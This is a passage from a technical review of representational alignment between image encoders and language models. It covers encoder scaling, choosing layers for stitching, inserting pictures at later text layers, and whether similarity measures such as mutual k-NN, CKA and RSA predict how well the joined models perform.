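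The comparison by size used a middle layer of each Qwen3.5 model, so it doesn't show whether the best depth shifts as models grow. On CT scans, the 9B model's last layer did almost as well as its middle layer, with AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.805 when using the final block of the image encoder and 1,600 training pairs. In a test with 100 pairs, a language model's input layer did worse than its middle layer (0.665 compared with 0.707). A fitted map can give no weight to directions that only serve next-word prediction, which may be why the last layer loses much less here than on mutual k-NN.

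### Growth on the image side

Agreement between two models can't rise far if one of them represents the scenes poorly. Gröger and colleagues found signs of this limit in video. They compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a video encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of clips, with the usual three language-model families. Calibrated mutual k-NN rose clearly with language ability for the two largest encoders, Large and Huge, but rose little for the smaller two. Calibrated CKA showed no trend at any encoder size.

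*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also found that shared neighbours increase with model size across 143 video-text pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* found only a slight increase with a later version of VideoMAE, and none with an audio encoder. It used different data in both cases, and Koepke and colleagues suggest that terse audio captions may have limited the scores. The video evidence therefore supports a trend with strong encoders, but its steepness varies between studies.

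Alignment on WIT levelled off for newer language models with all four sizes of DINOv2, so a weak image encoder doesn't seem to be the cause. However, the three smaller DINOv2 models learned largely by imitating the biggest one, so the four are not independent. A stronger encoder with different training could still reveal further growth, and Koepke and colleagues leave scaling the image and language models together to future work.

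For image encoders, too, the amount and kind of training can matter more than size. Balestriero and LeCun trained three image encoders from scratch. A small one trained on the most samples agreed better with their text JEPA than a larger one trained on fewer. In another experiment, training an image encoder five times longer raised its mutual k-NN with a text JEPA from 0.065 to 0.077.

They tested the objective on both vision and language, using 7,000 video clips with 20 captions each. For the image encoder, good views were different frames of one clip, and bad views were crops of a single frame.

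| | Text encoder, bad views | Text encoder, good views |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, bad views | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Image encoder, good views | 0.043 | 0.067 |

Better pairs helped both image and text encoders, but helped text encoders much more. Frames of the same clip are often nearly identical, so switching from crops to frames may change the pairs less than switching from two copies of one caption to captions by two people. Training on frames instead of crops also lowered the image encoder's agreement with DINOv2, which itself learned from crops, from 0.144 to 0.132. An image encoder can therefore become more like a text model while becoming less like another image model.

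Whether the image encoder or the text model matters more depends on the data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the choice of image encoder accounted for 99% of the variation in AUROC on CT scans, while the choice of text model accounted for 98.5% of the variation in matching error on Flickr30k. These percentages partly reflect which models were compared. The CT experiments included 15 image encoders designed for 3D scans, video or 2D images. The Flickr30k comparison included only two readouts of DINOv2 and one of DINOv3 on the image side, so the text model was bound to account for most of the variation.

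## Joining models at the matched layers as a test

The measures so far compare two models that exchange no information. If an image layer and a text layer arrange scenes alike, it should also be easy to connect them, so that a photograph can be used to retrieve its caption or a language model can answer questions about a picture. Several groups have built such connections, with mixed evidence that the most similar layers are the best ones to join.

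### Choosing layers for a small connecting map

Gröger and colleagues (2025) used mutual k-NN to decide where to connect an image model and a text model. They froze both models, so training did not change either model's weights.

1. Score all layer pairs on about 5,000 captioned pictures and keep the best pair. (This choice was stable across repeated samples.)
2. Compute the vectors at those two layers for 80,000 captioned COCO photographs.
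3. Train two small maps, one for each model, into a shared space of 512 dimensions. The objective rewards them for placing each photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions.
4. Test the maps on new data. A photograph's predicted class is the one whose name lies closest to it in the shared space, and its retrieved caption is the closest caption.

Across layer pairs from several model combinations, those with higher mutual k-NN also tended to give better classification once joined. The rank correlation was strong, but Gröger and colleagues measured it with an extra term in the training objective, a regulariser that penalises the maps for changing which items are similar:

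total loss = matching loss + λ × (R for images + R for text)

R measures how far each item's similarities to all the others, converted to probabilities, diverge before and after the map. With this penalty, pictures and captions can come together only to the extent that their neighbourhoods already match, so some correlation with mutual k-NN is built into the method.

The table shows the effects of the layers and the regulariser separately, for RoBERTa and the giant DINOv2 joined by linear maps. All values are accuracies in percent.

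| Test | Last layers | Best-matching layers | Best-matching layers with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 75.6 | 79.7 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 9.9 | 10.5 | 24.7 |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Average of seven classification tests | 37.8 | 38.8 | 52.1 |
| Flickr30k, finding the caption | 32.5 | 35.3 | 65.8 |
| Flickr30k, finding the picture | 22.1 | 24.0 | 53.7 |

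Changing the layers adds about one point to average classification accuracy, and the regulariser adds 13. (The paper's own figures of 2.5% and 68.4% aren't comparable. The first is the change in average accuracy, while the second averages the relative gains on each test and starts from the last layers. Calculated the second way, the change of layers alone lowers accuracy by 2%.)

However, RoBERTa is a weak test of layer selection, because its best text layer is its last and the best image layer is almost the last. Llama 3 8B is a better test, because its best text layer is about three-quarters of the way through. With Llama, changing only the layers raised STL-10 accuracy from 68.9% to 85.3% and the success rate for finding Flickr30k pictures from 11.5% to 21.5%.

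Across all four model combinations, selecting layers improved all 16 retrieval scores, but it improved only 49 of 88 classification scores and lowered 38. This is probably because retrieval uses full captions like those in the selection data, whereas classification uses short phrases containing a class name, often for specialised subjects such as aircraft models or satellite images. The results also depend on the measure used to select layers. With RoBERTa, the layers chosen by CKA did worse than the last layers on three of four tests, including CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 23.3%, compared with 34.0% for the last layers.

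The regulariser's large effect is evidence that the existing arrangements are useful. Maps trained with it left each model's neighbourhoods almost intact and worked much better on new pictures than maps that were free to distort them. Its advantage shrank when Gröger and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of web images to the training pairs, as expected if the existing structure substitutes for data. The joined models still fell well short of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs and finds the right Flickr30k caption 88.1% of the time.

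### Feeding pictures into later text layers

Systems that answer questions about pictures usually connect the two models at other layers. LLaVA, a widely used open system, takes patch vectors from near the end of a CLIP encoder, passes them through a small trained network and places them among the word vectors at the language model's input. This joins a late image layer to the start of the text model, where neighbourhoods generally match poorly.

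Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding*, made an early layer-by-layer comparison of a CLIP-type image encoder and Flan-T5 to look for a better place to join them. Flan-T5 is a Google model in which an encoder processes the prompt and a decoder produces the answer. Mutual k-NN on COCO was highest at the last layers of the image encoder and the text encoder. The comparison must come from a later revision of the paper, since it uses the 2024 measure of Huh and colleagues. Flan-T5's encoder doesn't have to predict the next token, so the result fits the earlier one for RoBERTa.

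The usual design uses a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses a picture into a few vectors, and passes those vectors to the text encoder. The new design passed them directly to the decoder. Question-answering accuracy rose from 57.7% to 63.3%, and BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with human captions, rose from 0.238 to 0.364. The Q-Former in the new design also received the encoded prompt, so depth isn't the only difference. When the Q-Former didn't receive the prompt, the model learned more slowly but reached similar caption scores.

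In *DeepInsert*, Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to LLaVA. They first compared its language model, Vicuna, layer by layer with a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder. For both encoders, the deeper the Vicuna layer, the better it matched the late image layers. They then retrained LLaVA so that words still passed through every text layer but pictures entered at layer 4, 8 or 12, out of 32 layers in the 7B model and 40 in the 13B model.

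| Pictures enter at | 7B accuracy, eight tests | 7B time per forward pass | 7B fine-tuning time | 13B accuracy, eight tests | 13B time per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 58.2% | 101.1 ms | 45 h 32 min | 60.5% | 154.4 ms |
| Layer 4 | 58.3% | 93.8 ms | 42 h 1 min | 60.5% | 139.4 ms |
| Layer 8 | 56.9% | 89.1 ms | 39 h 46 min | 59.6% | 130.9 ms |
| Layer 12 | 54.9% | 84.5 ms | 36 h 48 min | Not reported | Not reported |

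Skipping four layers saves 7 to 10% of the running time without reducing accuracy. Skipping twelve saves 16% in the smaller model but lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. In an audio model, sounds could enter much later with little loss. When they entered at layer 24 of 32, average classification scores fell only from 51.4 to 50.1 and running time fell by 31%. One suggested reason is that the audio model represents a recording with 32 vectors, while LLaVA uses 576 for a picture.

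The best depth for inserting pictures is about 0.1, far earlier than the relative depth of 0.73 to 0.86 at which next-token models best match image models. Inserting a picture at layer 25 of 32 would leave the language model only seven layers to relate it to the question. DeepInsert therefore shows that pictures can skip the first text layers, but not that the best-matching layers are the best place to join the models. A small network trained to choose the insertion layer also settled on a depth of about 0.14, but its reward combined accuracy with speed, so the result depends on how much weight speed received.

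*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found something similar in the early layers of a frozen language model. It connected an image encoder to the model's input with a single trained linear map, then applied sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's vector down into a small number of recurring features, such as a topic or a kind of object. The image representations came to fit the features the model uses for language only in its middle to later layers. Because the language model's weights hadn't changed, this fit can't be the result of the model adapting to images.

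### Training a language model towards an image model

Another way to test whether similarity is useful is to increase it deliberately. In 2026, Gan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, added a similarity term to the usual training objective:

loss = next-token loss + λ × (1 − S)

S is the similarity between a language-model layer's vectors for a batch of captions and a fixed image model's vectors for the matching pictures. One version of the method measures S with CKA. The language model receives no pictures during training or afterwards.

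Gan and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models with and without this term. With the CKA version, scores on the GSM8K math problems rose for six of the seven. Llama-3-8B rose from 41.6 to 43.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 75.0 to 76.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.4 to 47.1%. The average gain was 1.1 points, or about 15 of the test's 1,319 problems. On the five other tests, mostly of commonsense reasoning, average gains were 0.3 to 0.6 points.

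Gan and colleagues highlight larger gains, such as 2.65 points on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B, but these use the best of three versions of the term for each model and test. That favours lucky results, just as picking the best cell of a layer grid does. The general trend towards improvement is more convincing than the size of any one gain. It also appeared when they trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, with the CKA version raising average accuracy by 1.2 points over five runs.

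An image model with random weights produced smaller gains than a trained one, so the benefit isn't only a side effect of adding a penalty. Of the GPT-2 layers tested, the second-to-last worked best on average, though some tasks did better with other layers.

GSM8K scores improved most in this experiment, but Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between GSM8K scores and alignment across existing models. Those models differ in their mathematics training, which could hide a small effect of alignment, whereas this experiment changes only the objective.

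### Whether a higher score predicts a better joined model

In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared similarity with usefulness on a larger scale. They paired each of 70 image encoders with each of three small language models and trained all 210 pairs in the same way as LLaVA. For each language model, they correlated the encoders' similarity scores with their average results on 11 tests.

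Mutual k-NN had a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.47 with the results, and RSA had −0.07 to 0.13. A simpler test that didn't use the language model did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.60. It measured how well an encoder's nearest neighbours predict a picture's class.

One change to the vectors made similarity far more informative. Whitening rescales a layer's directions so that they all vary by about the same amount:

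new vector = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ(z − μ)

Here z is the original vector and μ is the average vector. U holds the principal directions and Λ their variances, and the small constant ε limits how much whitening amplifies noise in directions with almost no variance. After whitening, the average correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.75 for mutual k-NN and from 0.02 to 0.71 for RSA. Yang and colleagues reached 0.85 with a whitened version of mutual k-NN that compares pictures patch by patch.

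A plausible explanation is that a trained connection can amplify weak directions. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, it dominates the distances between items, but a linear map can make the variances equal by multiplying the weaker direction by ten. Raw similarity can therefore fail to reflect information that a joined model can use.

The patch-based measure's predictions hardly changed with the choice of text layer. This doesn't show where to join two models, because Yang and colleagues compared different image encoders and always fed the pictures into the language model at its input.

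### What a successful connection leaves open

Training a connection can also create agreement that wasn't there before. In DeepInsert, feeding pictures into an existing LLaVA at layer 12 without retraining lowered its POPE score from 86.0 to 56.3. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. A version retrained for layer 12 scored 83.9, so most of the compatibility at that layer came from the retraining.

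*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that model stitching, in which a small trained map feeds the early layers of one network into the late layers of another, can succeed even when the networks were trained on unrelated tasks. The paper stitched a network trained on plain patches of ten colours into one trained to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. The combination classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The map only had to send each colour to the region for one digit, such as red to 0 and green to 1. Random vectors grouped into ten clusters also worked.

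Tests on new captions and classes are harder to pass with an arbitrary assignment learned in training, because it wouldn't extend to them. Gröger and colleagues use STL-10 and CIFAR-10 to test new classes, but eight of the ten classes in each, including cats, dogs and trucks, are among COCO's labelled object categories, so they probably appeared in thousands of the captions used to train the maps. The low accuracy on pet breeds, which COCO captions rarely name, better indicates how far the connection extends.

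The result also depends on how the map is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that maps trained only to make the final answer correct can produce vectors unlike any the receiving network normally processes. With such maps, a layer can even score as more similar to another layer than to itself. The paper recommends training the map to reproduce the receiving layer's own vectors. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, since it penalises errors in directions that later layers ignore.

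A useful control, from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is to stitch from a network with random weights to measure how much the map achieves by itself. The same paper proves an upper bound on the error after stitching that depends on kernel alignment. Under the theorem's conditions, high alignment guarantees a small error, but networks with low alignment may still stitch well, as the effect of whitening also suggests.

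A connection that passes these controls still doesn't prove that both models use the structure they share. Gröger and colleagues map vectors from late layers of two frozen networks but don't test what the networks do with those vectors, so the shared neighbourhoods could be a by-product that neither network uses to produce its output. Testing for use means changing the shared structure inside an unmodified model and measuring the effect on its output. Murphy and Brostow did this for image classifiers and language models using rotated directions, which had about a fifth of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.
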